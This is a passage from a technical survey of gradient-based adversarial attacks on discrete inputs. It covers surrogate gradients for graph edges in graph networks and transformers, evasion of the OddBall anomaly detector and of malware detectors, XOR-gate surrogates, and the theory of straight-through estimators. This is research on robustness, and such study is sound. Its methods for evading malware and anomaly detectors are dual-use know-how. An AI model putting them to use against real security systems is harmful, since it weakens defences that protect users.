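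*Q-MALDetect* (2026) separates attacks that change features from attacks that change reconstructed programs. It also calculates success only over malware that the detector caught before the attack. Al-Dujaili's figures include programs that the detector already missed, which is why the ordinary network's evasion rate was 8.1% with no attack.

Attackers can add to real Android apps by transplanting code from harmless ones. *More Is Never Less* (2026) studies monotone detectors as a defence against such attacks. A monotone detector's malware score never falls when a program gains features, so additions alone cannot turn a detected program into an undetected one, however the attacker searches or rounds. The paper reports that, among the detectors with the best trade-offs, only its monotone detector, MALSETS, was never evaded. The guarantee holds only if inserted code never switches features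 off. When features record sequences of calls, an insertion can do that, as in the read example, and the score could fall.

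## Replacement functions for graph edges

The adjacency matrix A records a graph's edges as a table of bits, with one row and one column per node. Some graph models can run unchanged when the entries of A are fractions, while others need a replacement function for nearly every step that uses the edges.

### Why simple graph networks accept fractional edges

In a graph convolutional network (GCN), each layer replaces a node's features with a weighted sum of its own features and those of its neighbours. Elinas, Bonilla and Tiao (2019), in *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data*, write a two-layer version as

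output = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ ), where Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2)

Here X holds the node features, W₀ and W₁ are learned weights, I links each node to itself, and D holds the node degrees (the row sums of A + I). If an edge joins nodes i and j, node j has weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) in node i's sum.

Suppose node u has one neighbour, and the attacker considers an edge of value p from u to a node w that has no neighbours. The degrees of u and w, including each node's link to itself, are 2 + p and 1 + p, so the weight of w in u's sum is p / √((2 + p)(1 + p)). The weight is 0 at p = 0, 0.26 at p = 0.5 and 0.41 at p = 1. Additions, multiplications and square roots work on fractions, so the attacker can use the GCN as its own replacement function.

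### How graph transformers use the edges

In a graph transformer, every node can draw information from every other node through attention. The model computes a score wᵢⱼ for each pair of nodes, and node j gets a share of node i's attention equal to e^(wᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of e^(wᵢₖ) over all nodes k. These shares don't depend on the edges, so the designers must supply the graph's structure another way. Foth and colleagues attacked five transformers that each do this in a different way.

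| Model | How the edges enter | Step that needs replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Tables indexed by node degree and by path length | Both table lookups |
| SAN | Eigenvectors, and separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs | Both |
| GPS | Eigenvectors, and messages between neighbours | Both |
| Polynormer | Attention restricted to neighbours in some layers | The restriction |
| GRIT | Probabilities of moving between nodes in a random walk | None |

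GRIT needs no special treatment because a random walk can follow fractional edges. If a node has edges with weights 1 and 0.5, the walk takes them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. GRIT also uses the logarithm of one plus the degree, which is defined for fractional degrees such as 2.4.

### Degrees

Graphormer adds the table entry for a node's degree to the node's features. A degree of 2.4 has no entry, so the replacement interpolates: it takes 0.6 times the entry for 2 plus 0.4 times the entry for 3. When every edge is 0 or 1, every degree is a whole number and the formula returns the original entry, so it satisfies the agreement condition.

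The slopes are less satisfactory, because adding and removing an edge change the same degree and so always receive the same slope. Near a whole number, that slope can't be right for both. Suppose the entries for degrees 1, 2 and 3 are the single numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. For a node with two neighbours, adding an edge lowers the value by 0.4, and removing one lowers it by 0.3. Just above degree 2, the slope is −0.4, which is right for additions but implies that a removal would raise the value. Just below degree 2, the slope is 0.3, which is right for removals but implies that an addition would raise the value.

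The search starts at the original graph, which lies on these kinks. Foth and colleagues allow kinks but still require gradients, because the alternative is to search an enormous number of graphs without them.

### Path lengths

Graphormer also adds a learned number, b, to the attention score of each pair of nodes, depending on how many hops apart they are. The replacement gives each edge a cost of 1/p, where p is its value, and finds the cheapest path. It then interpolates between table entries, as it does for degrees. An existing edge costs 1 and a missing edge has infinite cost, so on bits the cheapest path has its ordinary length and the agreement condition holds. (The paper gives the cost of a missing edge as minus infinity, presumably a slip, since every cheapest path would then use missing edges.)

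The reciprocal keeps improbable edges from shortening paths. Suppose two nodes are three hops apart, the attacker considers a direct edge between them, and the table entries are 1.0 for one hop, 0.4 for two and 0.1 for three.

| Value of new edge, p | Cost, 1/p | Path length used | Number added to the score | Slope with respect to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
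| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Below p = 1/3, the new edge is longer than the old three-hop path, so it doesn't change the shortest path and gets no gradient through the path length. It doesn't shorten the path between any other pair of nodes either, because any route through the new edge would be shorter if it took the old path instead. The threshold is 1/2 for nodes two hops apart and 1/8 for nodes eight hops apart.

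If an attack starts with flip values near 0, path lengths therefore don't help it choose which edges to add until gradients from the degree table have moved an edge past the threshold. Path lengths can guide deletions from the start, because lowering an existing edge from 1 to 0.9 immediately raises its length to 1.11, which changes the path length unless another path is equally short.

### Attention restricted by edges

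Polynormer's local layers let a node attend only to its neighbours. The replacement lets it attend to every node but adds the logarithm of the edge value to each score, which multiplies that node's share by the edge value before the shares are rescaled:

share of node j = pᵢⱼ e^(wᵢⱼ) / Σₖ pᵢₖ e^(wᵢₖ)

If a node has two neighbours and a possible third, all with equal scores, the third gets a share of p/(2 + p). This share is 0 when the edge is absent (p = 0), 0.2 at p = 0.5 and 1/3 when the edge is present (p = 1), so the formula matches the original for binary inputs. SAN uses the same replacement for linked pairs, and uses 1 − p instead of p in its separate attention for unlinked pairs. GPS multiplies each neighbour's message by p, which also matches the original for binary inputs.

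The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity and its slope there is undefined, so Foth and colleagues keep p at or above 10⁻⁹. A missing edge therefore still has a tiny share of attention. This share would be noticeable only if the missing node's score were about 20 higher than the real neighbours' scores, since e²⁰ is about 5 × 10⁸.

### Eigenvectors

SAN and GPS describe each node using eigenvectors of the graph's normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where D now leaves out links from nodes to themselves. An eigenvector contains one number per node, and multiplying it by L only scales it, by a factor called its eigenvalue. The entries of L change smoothly with the edges, but the eigenvectors are awkward to differentiate because their signs are arbitrary, their gradients become unstable when two eigenvalues are close, and a repeated eigenvalue has many equally correct sets of eigenvectors.

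Foth and colleagues therefore use the first-order approximation mentioned earlier. If uᵢ and λᵢ are the original eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and δL is the change in the Laplacian, the estimates are

new λᵢ ≈ λᵢ + uᵢᵀ δL uᵢ

new uᵢ ≈ uᵢ + Σⱼ [ uⱼᵀ δL uᵢ / (λᵢ − λⱼ) ] uⱼ, summed over the j with λⱼ ≠ λᵢ

The smallest case that shows the error is a path of three nodes that becomes a triangle when the attacker joins its ends.

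| | Original path | Triangle, estimated | Triangle, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 0, 1, 2 | 0.04, 1.50, 1.46 | 0, 1.50, 1.50 |
| Eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue | 0.50, 0.71, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.62, 0.56 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |

The estimates move in the right direction but miss the exact values, even though the triangle is a graph with binary edges. The error can be much larger when eigenvalues are close, because the formula divides by their difference, so a gap of 0.01 multiplies a term by 100.

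The triangle has the eigenvalue 1.5 twice, so its eigenvectors for that value are not unique. An attack that starts from such a graph must use one set of them, and if that set is poorly chosen, an arbitrarily small change in an edge makes the eigenvectors jump. Foth's group chooses the set that varies continuously under the change being considered.

The group also tested an alternative that agrees much more closely. It separates repeated eigenvalues by at least 0.0001 while keeping the eigenvectors the same, then differentiates the decomposition directly. The relaxed model therefore uses the altered graph's own eigenvectors instead of an estimate.

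### Results on five transformers

The attacks targeted trained models with fixed weights, using the first 50 test graphs of each dataset and four random seeds. Each adaptive attack, which uses the replacements built for its target model, ran for 125 steps, then drew 20 graphs from the final flip probabilities and kept the most damaging one. Baselines included a random search with the same number of model runs and a transfer attack, which computed the flips against a GCN and applied them to the transformer.

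CLUSTER is a set of artificial graphs with about 117 nodes each, in which the model sorts nodes into six groups after seeing one labelled node from each group. The adaptive attacks were the strongest against all five transformers, except at the smallest budgets. Most of their edge flips involved the labelled nodes, where one would expect such graphs to be weak. Random flips also did considerable damage, so CLUSTER is not a very demanding test of the gradients.

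Reddit Threads is a more demanding dataset. Its graphs average 24 users, with edges connecting those who replied to each other, and the model decides whether a thread is a discussion. The nodes have no features, so only the edges matter. Random search never worked well there, while the adaptive attacks were much stronger than the baselines against Graphormer, GRIT and GPS, which suggests that their gradients were informative. SAN was the exception, as edge flips computed against the GCN damaged it more than the adaptive attack did. The team could not train a comparable Polynormer on these data.

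In a third test, the models classified news stories as real or fake based on how users had retweeted them. The attacker could not alter existing retweets but could attach real users from other stories. During the search, a user may be only partly attached, so the relaxed model weights each added user by the probability that at least one of their edges exists. A user with two possible edges, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, counts as 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 of a node. Changing 2% of the edges halved some models' accuracy.

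### The SAN exception

As with thermometer encoding, an attack transferred from another model beat one designed for the target, SAN. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, note that most defended graph networks hold up well against transfer attacks but fail badly against adaptive ones. The opposite result on SAN therefore suggests that the adaptive attack was weak.

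Foth and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector approximation may add noise to the gradient or make the objective harder to optimise. The approximation can't be a sufficient explanation, because GPS uses it too and the adaptive attack on GPS worked. Other differences between the models might matter. On Reddit Threads, SAN used 18 eigenvectors and GPS used 13, and the two models processed them with different kinds of network.

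An ablation, in which the team switched parts of the attack on and off, gives some further evidence. The table shows SAN's accuracy after attacks on 1% of edges for CLUSTER and 10% for the two news datasets, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. All the gradient attacks shown for news data use the weighting for partly attached users.

| Gradient used | CLUSTER | Political news | Celebrity news |
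|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and estimated eigenvectors | 54.0 | 83.5 | 91.5 |
| Attention and directly differentiated eigenvectors | 54.4 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Attention only | 53.9 | 77.5 | 91.5 |
| None (random baseline) | 65.7 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| No attack | 76.1 | 86.0 | 98.0 |

Differentiating the decomposition directly worked about as well as estimating it, so approximation error was probably not the main difficulty on these datasets. On political news, omitting the eigenvectors made the attack stronger, which suggests that their gradient misdirected the search however the attacker computed it. But the difference was only about three graphs out of 50, and the ablation did not include Reddit Threads, where the original failure occurred.

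The celebrity news results should be read with similar caution. In the ablation, the random baseline beat every gradient attack, the best of which left accuracy at 89.5%. Foth's group calls SAN surprisingly robust on the news data, based on the strongest of nine attacks and not just the adaptive one. But when random flips do better than gradients, a better gradient attack might still find much more damaging changes.

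### Which replacements mattered

Using every replacement did not always produce the strongest attack. On CLUSTER, an attack with both of Graphormer's replacements reduced accuracy from 77.89% to 52.61%, while an attack with only one of them reduced it to 46.78%. When the attacker could not change the labelled nodes' edges, using both worked better, with accuracy at 60.00% compared with 68.45% for the same single replacement. Foth and colleagues recommend trying the replacements separately as well as together.

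For attacks that attach users, the weighting for partly attached users accounted for nearly all of the effect. On celebrity news, it lowered Graphormer's accuracy to 38.5% without any gradient from the degree or path tables, compared with 38.0% when the attack used all three replacements. The other two replacements without the weighting lowered accuracy only to 53.5%.

The attack on GRIT also worked without part of its gradient. On CLUSTER, the full gradient reduced accuracy to 44.07%. Ignoring the gradients of the random-walk probabilities reduced it to 49.51%, still far below the random baseline's 69.13%. An attacker can therefore save computation by leaving a compute-heavy step out of the backward pass, if enough of the edge's effect reaches the loss through other paths in the model.

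### Computing the loss on bits or on fractions

Even when a model accepts fractional edges, the attacker can run it only on binary edges and use a surrogate only in the backward pass. *BinarizedAttack* (2021) introduced such an attack against OddBall, a system for detecting anomalous nodes. OddBall counts each node's neighbours, N, and the edges among the node and its neighbours, E. The logarithms of these counts tend to lie near a straight line, and OddBall flags nodes far from it. The attacker changes edges before OddBall fits the line, so that chosen nodes look normal.

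Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, extended the work and compared three attacks:

- ContinuousA treats all edges as fractions, runs gradient descent until it converges, and then flips the edges that moved furthest, up to the budget.
- GradMaxSearch flips one edge per round, choosing the largest gradient that points in a possible direction.
- BinarizedAttack works like the straight-through attack described earlier, with one latent variable per pair of nodes that flips the pair when it reaches 0.5.

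BinarizedAttack discourages flips by adding λ times the sum of the latent variables to the loss, instead of fixing a budget during the search. It repeats the search for several values of λ. For each budget, it then takes the best graph it found with that number of flips.

Suppose a target has four neighbours with no edges between them, so N and E are both 4, and OddBall's line predicts E = 8. If the line stays fixed, the attacker's loss is (4 − 8)² = 16. ContinuousA can set all six possible edges between the neighbours to 2/3, which adds 4 to E and brings the loss to 0. But with a budget of two, it can add only two of those edges to the real graph, where the loss is then 4. BinarizedAttack avoids this false zero because it only evaluates graphs in which each edge is either present or absent.

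Zhu's group tested the attacks on six graphs with about 1,000 to 5,200 nodes, changing less than 2% of the edges. BinarizedAttack and GradMaxSearch lowered the targets' anomaly scores by up to about 90%, and ContinuousA did much worse. BinarizedAttack was best in every case, and its lead over GradMaxSearch grew as the attacks changed more edges. It also did best on three graphs against a simplified GCN trained to recognise anomalies.

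These results don't show that relaxed attacks are generally worse. ContinuousA applies the budget only at the end, when it chooses edges once. The attacks on transformers enforce the budget at every step and test 20 candidate graphs, which removes much of that disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues did not include an attack of this kind.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, combine the two approaches in their Differentiable Graph Attack. It stores a real number for every possible edge but draws a sparser graph, with k edges per node, before each gradient step. Running the network on the full table would be slow, and it could blur the differences between nodes because every node would receive messages from all the others. The attack nearly matched the best existing methods with about a sixth of the computing time. Its convergence guarantee has the form

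average squared gradient ≤ constant × ( initial excess loss / T + average sampling error )

where T is the number of steps. More steps shrink the first term but not the second, so a small k saves time at the cost of a weaker guarantee.

Elinas and colleagues worked on a related problem, learning a graph's edges in order to classify its nodes. They found training much more stable with the relaxation, which allows fractional edges, than with binary edges. But their classifier can keep the fractional edges when it makes predictions, so it doesn't face the rounding step that hurts ContinuousA.

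### How reliable edge gradients are

For edges, too, the slope at the current bit can misstate the effect of a flip. In the earlier GCN example, the weight of w in u's sum has a slope of 0.71 at p = 0 and 0.24 at p = 1. Adding the edge changes the weight by 0.41, so the slope at p = 0 overstates the effect by 73%.

This error depends on the nodes' degrees, so it can change the ranking of flips. If u and w each had ten neighbours already, the weight would be p/(11 + p). Its slope at p = 0 is 0.091, which overstates the real change of 0.083 between p = 0 and p = 1 by only 9%. To the extent that the loss follows these weights, the gradient favours new edges between poorly connected nodes more than it should.

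*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) reduces the error by averaging the slope over the whole flip. Its attack, AtkSE, uses the ordinary gradient to select 64 candidate edges, then averages each one's slope at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In the example with one neighbour, the average is 0.36, much closer to the true 0.41 than the ordinary gradient's 0.71.

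With infinitely many points, the average would equal the real effect of the flip, which an attacker can also get by running the model once more with the edge flipped. AtkSE processes 16 candidates together, so 64 candidates take 20 gradient computations instead of 64 extra runs. Batching introduces a small error when candidates in the same batch affect each other.

AtkSE also deals with two sources of noise in the gradients. It is a poisoning attack, meaning the victim trains on the altered graph. The attacker doesn't know the victim's network, so it takes gradients from a surrogate model that it trains itself. When Liu's group retrained the surrogate 500 times from different random weights, two edges had average gradients of about 0.004 and 0.007, but their ranges overlapped. A single training run could therefore rank the less effective edge first. The gradients also fluctuated under small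 random changes to the node features that didn't affect the model's accuracy much. AtkSE averages the gradients over five noisy copies of the features and carries over part of the gradient from earlier rounds.

With 5% of the edges changed, AtkSE was the strongest attack in seven of eight comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of GCN victims. Meta-Self, an earlier attack, uses the gradient at the current bits.

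| Dataset | No attack | Meta-Self | AtkSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| Cora-ML | 84.0 | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Citeseer | 69.9 | 60.4 | 59.5 |
| Polblogs | 95.4 | 75.8 | 71.5 |

Each remedy strengthened the attack slightly. When Liu and colleagues removed the averaging over the flip, accuracy after the attack rose by an average of 0.8 points across the eight comparisons. It rose by 0.9 points without the carried-over gradients and by 0.5 without the noisy copies. The noise from retraining disappears when the attacker knows the model's weights, as in the attacks on transformers, but the slope still changes during a flip.

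## Why the choice of surrogate decides whether the attack converges

Two surrogates can have the same value on every bit string and still lead an attack to different points, because the attack follows their gradients, which can differ. A two-input XOR gate is small enough to show this step by step.

### Four attacks on one XOR gate

Suppose a detector lets a program through when x XOR y is 1. The program starts at 00, so flipping either bit alone would succeed. The attacker tries four versions of PGD, each with a step of 0.1 and with x and y kept between 0 and 1. Three use a replacement function for the XOR gate. The fourth uses the STE, which thresholds the latent variables to get bits, runs the true gate on those bits, and takes the slopes of x + y − 2xy at the same bits.

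| Surrogate | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y − 2xy | Stops at (0.5, 0.5) after 5 steps | Reaches (1, 0) after 9 steps |
| (x − y)² | Never moves | Reaches (1, 0) after 9 steps |
| min(x + y, 2 − x − y) | Stops at (0.5, 0.5) after 5 steps | Alternates between (0.5, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.5) |
| STE with the slopes of x + y − 2xy | Alternates between 00 and 11 | Reaches 10 after 4 steps |

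Every attack fails from (0, 0) because all these surrogates are symmetric in x and y. When x equals y, the two slopes are equal, so each step changes both values by the same amount and x stays equal to y. The attack can then reach only the bit strings 00 and 11, where XOR is 0. To succeed with a symmetric surrogate, it needs something to break the tie, such as a random starting point or an update that changes one value at a time.

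The failures have different causes, though, and an uneven start doesn't cure all of them.

The slopes of x + y − 2xy are 1 − 2y and 1 − 2x, and both are 0 at (0.5, 0.5). This point is a saddle because it is the highest point on the line from 00 to 11 and the lowest on the line from 10 to 01. With plain gradient steps of size 0.1, the gap between x and y grows by 20% per step, so even a tiny gap eventually moves the attack away from the saddle. When the attack starts at (0.001, 0), the surrogate's value stays between 0.49 and 0.52 from step 10 to step 28, then climbs to 1 by step 38. An attacker who gave up at step 25 would have seen almost no progress for 15 steps.

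PGD uses only the signs of the slopes, so the gap between the two values does not grow while both are on the same side of 0.5. Starting from (0.03, 0) with a step of 0.15, PGD reaches (0.48, 0.45) and then alternates between that point and (0.63, 0.60) forever. A step no larger than the gap prevents this, because one value then crosses 0.5 before the other.

Random rounding can also make an attack succeed after it stalls at the saddle, because half of all draws from (0.5, 0.5) give an XOR of 1. But if a detector has 20 separate XOR gates that must all be 1, and the attack stalls at the saddle of each, only about one draw in a million succeeds.

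The slopes of (x − y)² are 2(x − y) and −2(x − y), which are both 0 wherever x equals y. The original input is therefore a minimum of this surrogate, and the attack cannot take its first step. The surrogate |x − y| fails in the same way if the software assigns a slope of 0 to its kink. An attack that starts at x = 1, y = 0 and tries to change XOR from 1 to 0 can move, because the slopes of (x − y)² at that point are 2 and −2.

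**False optimum.** The slopes of min(x + y, 2 − x − y) in x and y are both 1 when x + y is below 1 and both −1 when it is above 1. Because the slopes are always equal, the gap between x and y never changes, and an uneven start only shifts the point where the attack stalls. Success then depends on which step is the last, because thresholding (0.5, 0.4) at 0.5 gives 10, which evades the detector, while thresholding (0.6, 0.5) gives 11, which does not.

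With the STE, both slopes are 1 at 00 and −1 at 11, so the attack oscillates when the latent variables are equal, with both bits flipping together and then back, as they did for the two-feature detector. As with PGD at the saddle, a step no larger than the gap between the latent variables guarantees that one bit flips first. The STE is also the fastest of the four from (0.1, 0), because the attack succeeds as soon as one latent variable crosses 0.5, without having to reach 1.

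### Steepness and speed

The most common smooth surrogate for a threshold is a logistic curve, or sigmoid, with a sharpness s. Its slope at a distance d from the threshold is

s · σ(sd) · (1 − σ(sd))

Sharpness is the inverse of temperature. The curve rises by 1 in total at any sharpness, so making it steeper near the threshold makes it flatter elsewhere. The table shows how this affects a latent variable that must reach the threshold by plain gradient steps of size 0.1, when the slope of the loss with respect to the bit is 1.

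| Distance from threshold | Slope, s = 1 | Slope, s = 10 | Steps needed, s = 1 | Steps needed, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.97 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 21 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 44 | about 2,200 |

The sharp curve is better close to the threshold, roughly equal at a distance of 0.5, and impractical at a distance of 1. The identity would need 1, 5 and 10 steps at these three distances. An attack that keeps latent variables between 0 and 1 and thresholds them at 0.5 never has to move a variable more than 0.5 to reach the threshold, so a sharpness of 10 is workable. At a sharpness of 20, the slope at that distance is only 0.0009.

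### Annealing

Annealing combines the benefits of both curves. The attacker starts with a gentle slope, so that distant latent variables still move, and raises the sharpness as the attack proceeds.

With a replacement function, annealing also reduces the loss from rounding. A latent variable 0.2 above the threshold reaches the model as 0.55 at a sharpness of 1, 0.88 at 10 and 0.99995 at 50, so rounding at the end changes almost nothing. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) uses a similar curve for rounding to several levels, a sum of smooth steps, one per threshold, that becomes a staircase as the temperature falls to 0.

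However, sharpening also makes the bits harder to flip. At a sharpness of 50, the slope for the same latent variable is only 0.002, so a bit that took the wrong value early in the attack is unlikely to change back. With a backward-only surrogate, annealing affects only which latent variables still move.

Direct evidence for annealing is limited. In *FleXOR*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose stored weights pass through XOR gates. They raised the sharpness of their surrogate from 5 to 10 during the first part of training, but they raised the learning rate at the same time and did not separately report the effect of the gradual increase in sharpness. They also compared several fixed values and found that too high a sharpness kept training from finely adjusting the stored weights. Later in training, they doubled the sharpness whenever the learning rate fell, to counteract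 weight decay, a technique that pulls weights towards zero. Attacks normally don't apply weight decay to their latent variables, so they don't have this reason to raise the sharpness.

### XOR gates with many inputs

*FleXOR* compresses a network by storing fewer bits than it has weights. Each weight is the XOR of several stored bits, so ten weights might come from eight bits. To learn the stored bits, Lee and colleagues keep a real number xᵢ for each one and code bits as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. The XOR of n bits is then a product of signs, and the surrogate replaces each sign with a smooth curve, the hyperbolic tangent:

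f(x₁, …, xₙ) = (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ · tanh(Sx₁) · tanh(Sx₂) · … · tanh(Sxₙ)

where S is the sharpness. For two inputs, this is x + y − 2xy rewritten for bits coded as −1 and 1, with tanh supplying the fractional values.

Apart from a possible change of sign, the slope with respect to xᵢ is

S · (1 − tanh²(Sxᵢ)) · (product of tanh(Sxⱼ) over all the other inputs)

Every tanh is between −1 and 1, so each additional input shrinks the slope. If each of the other inputs has a tanh of 0.5, their product is 0.5 for a gate with two inputs, 0.06 for five and 0.002 for ten.

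The small slope is accurate for the relaxed gate. A tanh output of 0.5 corresponds to a bit that is 1 with probability 0.75, and the XOR of nine such bits is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. Changing the probability of a tenth bit therefore has almost no effect on the expected output. But once all the other bits have definite values, flipping the tenth bit always flips the output.

Lee's team fixed the problem by replacing tanh(Sxⱼ) with the sign of xⱼ for every input except xᵢ. The product of those signs is always 1 or −1, so the size of the slope depends only on xᵢ. An attacker can do the equivalent by computing the gate's slope at the current bits and using a smooth slope only for the threshold that produces the bit in question. The team still found that gates with two inputs trained best, and left larger gates to future work.

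They also compared three ways of handling the gates in a 32-layer image classifier with 0.8 stored bits per weight, using CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured accuracy after converting all stored values and gates to binary.

| Method | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| STE | Signs | Identity |
| Analog | tanh | Slope of tanh |
| *FleXOR* | Signs | Slope of tanh |

*FleXOR* reached the highest accuracy. The team attributes FleXOR's advantage over the analog method to using exact signs in the forward pass, so the loss reflects the effect of the binary gates. This agrees with the result on thermometer encoding, where BPDA worked far better when the forward pass stayed discrete.

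### NiMark's comparison of XOR surrogates

*NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares an XOR surrogate with the STE in a watermarking system that leaves the image unaltered. A network extracts features from the image and a secret message, rounds both sets to bits and XORs them to produce a separate key. Someone with the key can then recover the message from the image, or even from a photograph of a screen showing it.

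The forward pass uses true rounding and true XOR. For the backward pass, Wu and colleagues pass each feature through a sigmoid of sharpness 10 centred on 0.5 and combine the results p₁ and p₂ with p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. The slope for the image feature is then

(1 − 2p₂) · 10 · p₁(1 − p₁)

The factor 1 − 2p₂, the slope of the XOR formula, gives the correct direction and shrinks as the message feature approaches 0.5. With the image feature at 0.5, the slope is 2.41 when the message feature is 0.1, 1.16 when it is 0.4, and 0 when it is 0.5.

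On photographs of a screen, the decoder got 0.46% of message bits wrong with this surrogate and 4.14% wrong with the STE. For a 1,024-bit message, that is about 5 errors compared with 42.

The comparison changed both the slope of the rounding step and the treatment of XOR, so it can't show which mattered. The result also depends on what the STE replaced. If the identity replaces only the rounding, the XOR formula still supplies a slope of 1 − 2b, where b is the other bit, and the direction is always correct. If the identity replaces both the rounding and the XOR, the slope is always 1, which is the wrong direction whenever b is 1. Wu's group describes the STE as copying gradients from the output to the input, which suggests that it replaced both, but gives no details.

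Both *FleXOR* and *NiMark* train models and do not attack them. Their results show that the surrogate for an XOR gate can affect how well gradient descent works, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in an attack.

### Surrogates at the input and inside the model

The choice of surrogate slope at the input often makes no difference to PGD. The gradient that reaches a latent variable is the slope of the loss with respect to its bit times the slope of the surrogate. A positive surrogate slope leaves the sign of this gradient unchanged, and PGD often uses only the sign. With the same start and step size, the identity and a sigmoid of any sharpness therefore produce the same steps and the same bits throughout the attack.

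The argument holds only if the surrogate's slope is positive everywhere. A common alternative has slope 1 in a window around the threshold and 0 outside it, so the attack never updates a latent variable that is outside the window. Very sharp sigmoids can cause the same problem through rounding. At a sharpness of 100, a latent variable 0.2 above the threshold gives σ(20), which rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, so the computed slope is exactly 0. The argument also fails for attacks that use the size of the gradient, such as those that average gradients over several rounds before taking the sign.

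Several units in a model may pass gradients to the same input, and the surrogate determines how much each contributes. Suppose an input x, now at 0, feeds two threshold units. The first turns on when x reaches 0.1 and adds 1 to the attacker's loss. The second turns on when x reaches 0.9 and subtracts 2. The gradient at x is the first unit's surrogate slope minus twice the second's.

| Surrogate for both units | Gradient at x = 0 | Direction for x |
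|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 | Down |
| Sigmoid, sharpness 1 | 0.25 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.16 | Down |
| Sigmoid, sharpness 10 | 1.97 − 2 × 0.001 = 1.96 | Up |

The best direction depends on how far x can move. If x is a pixel that can rise by up to 0.5, it can turn on the first unit without the second, so the sharp surrogate gives the right direction. If x is a bit, it can only jump to 1, which turns on both units and changes the loss by −1. The identity gives exactly that value, while following the sharp surrogate leads to a flip that makes the attack worse.

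A good slope for a binary input is therefore wide enough to include the units that a flip can reach. The identity includes those units, but it also gives full weight to units that no flip could reach, such as one with a threshold of 5. Foth and colleagues faced a similar question in choosing replacements for graph models, because adding some of the gradients weakened the attack.

Surrogate slopes also multiply from layer to layer. If every threshold contributes a slope of 0.25, a path through ten of them multiplies the gradient by about one millionth. In a network with shortcuts between layers, another path might pass through only one threshold, and its gradient would determine the sign at the input even if the longer path had more influence on the real output. The identity surrogate has a slope of 1, so it doesn't shrink the gradient along either path.

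### What the convergence theory assumes

The STE follows a gradient that is not the gradient of the loss, so the main theoretical question is why this should reduce the loss at all. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu et al., 2019) answers this question for a two-layer network. The first layer applies the same weights, w, to several patches of the input and thresholds each result to a bit. The second layer computes a weighted sum of the bits. The correct outputs come from a network of the same form with unknown weights.

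Yin and colleagues assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and that the training data are unlimited. For a single input, the loss jumps as w changes and has no useful slope. Averaged over all possible inputs, it changes smoothly with the angle between w and the correct weights, so it has a true gradient. The group then compared this gradient with the average surrogate gradient for three slopes:

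- the identity, with slope 1 everywhere
- ReLU, with slope 1 above the threshold and 0 below it
- clipped ReLU, with slope 1 only between 0 and 1.

The surrogate gradients for the identity, ReLU and clipped ReLU all have a positive inner product with the true gradient, so they point less than 90 degrees away from it. The inner product for the identity is twice that for ReLU. With ReLU or clipped ReLU and small enough steps, the average loss falls at every step and the weights converge to a local minimum or a saddle point.

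The identity surrogate has no such guarantee, because its average gradient does not vanish at certain local minima. Near these minima, the surrogate gradient stays large but its component along the true gradient shrinks towards zero, so a step brings almost no descent and the loss begins to rise. A positive correlation between the surrogate and true gradients is therefore not enough for convergence.

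The experiments used deeper networks and activations with two or four bits. The table gives accuracy on test images.

| Network and task | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 2 | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

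The choice of surrogate hardly mattered in the shallow network but was decisive in the deepest one. To check that instability was the cause, the group took the four-bit ResNet-20 weights obtained with ReLU and clipped ReLU and continued training with the identity as the surrogate, at a very low learning rate. The training loss rose within 20 passes through the data, even though the starting weights were good.

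According to Yin's group, clipped ReLU succeeds because it resembles the discrete function, which is also flat at both ends. *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (2020) extends the theory to activations with more levels and suggests that a working surrogate should be monotone, like the discrete function. A surrogate for XOR has to rise with x when y is 0 and fall with x when y is 1, so a constant slope of 1 has the wrong sign when y is 1.

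*Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) drops the earlier assumption of unlimited data. It studies a network with binary weights and activations, again with Gaussian inputs. For n weights, it proves that a number of samples proportional to n² is enough for the weights, averaged over many steps, to approach the correct ones, and rounding that average then recovers them exactly. With a number proportional to n⁴, the current weights keep returning to the correct ones. For 100 weights, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 samples compared with 100 million.

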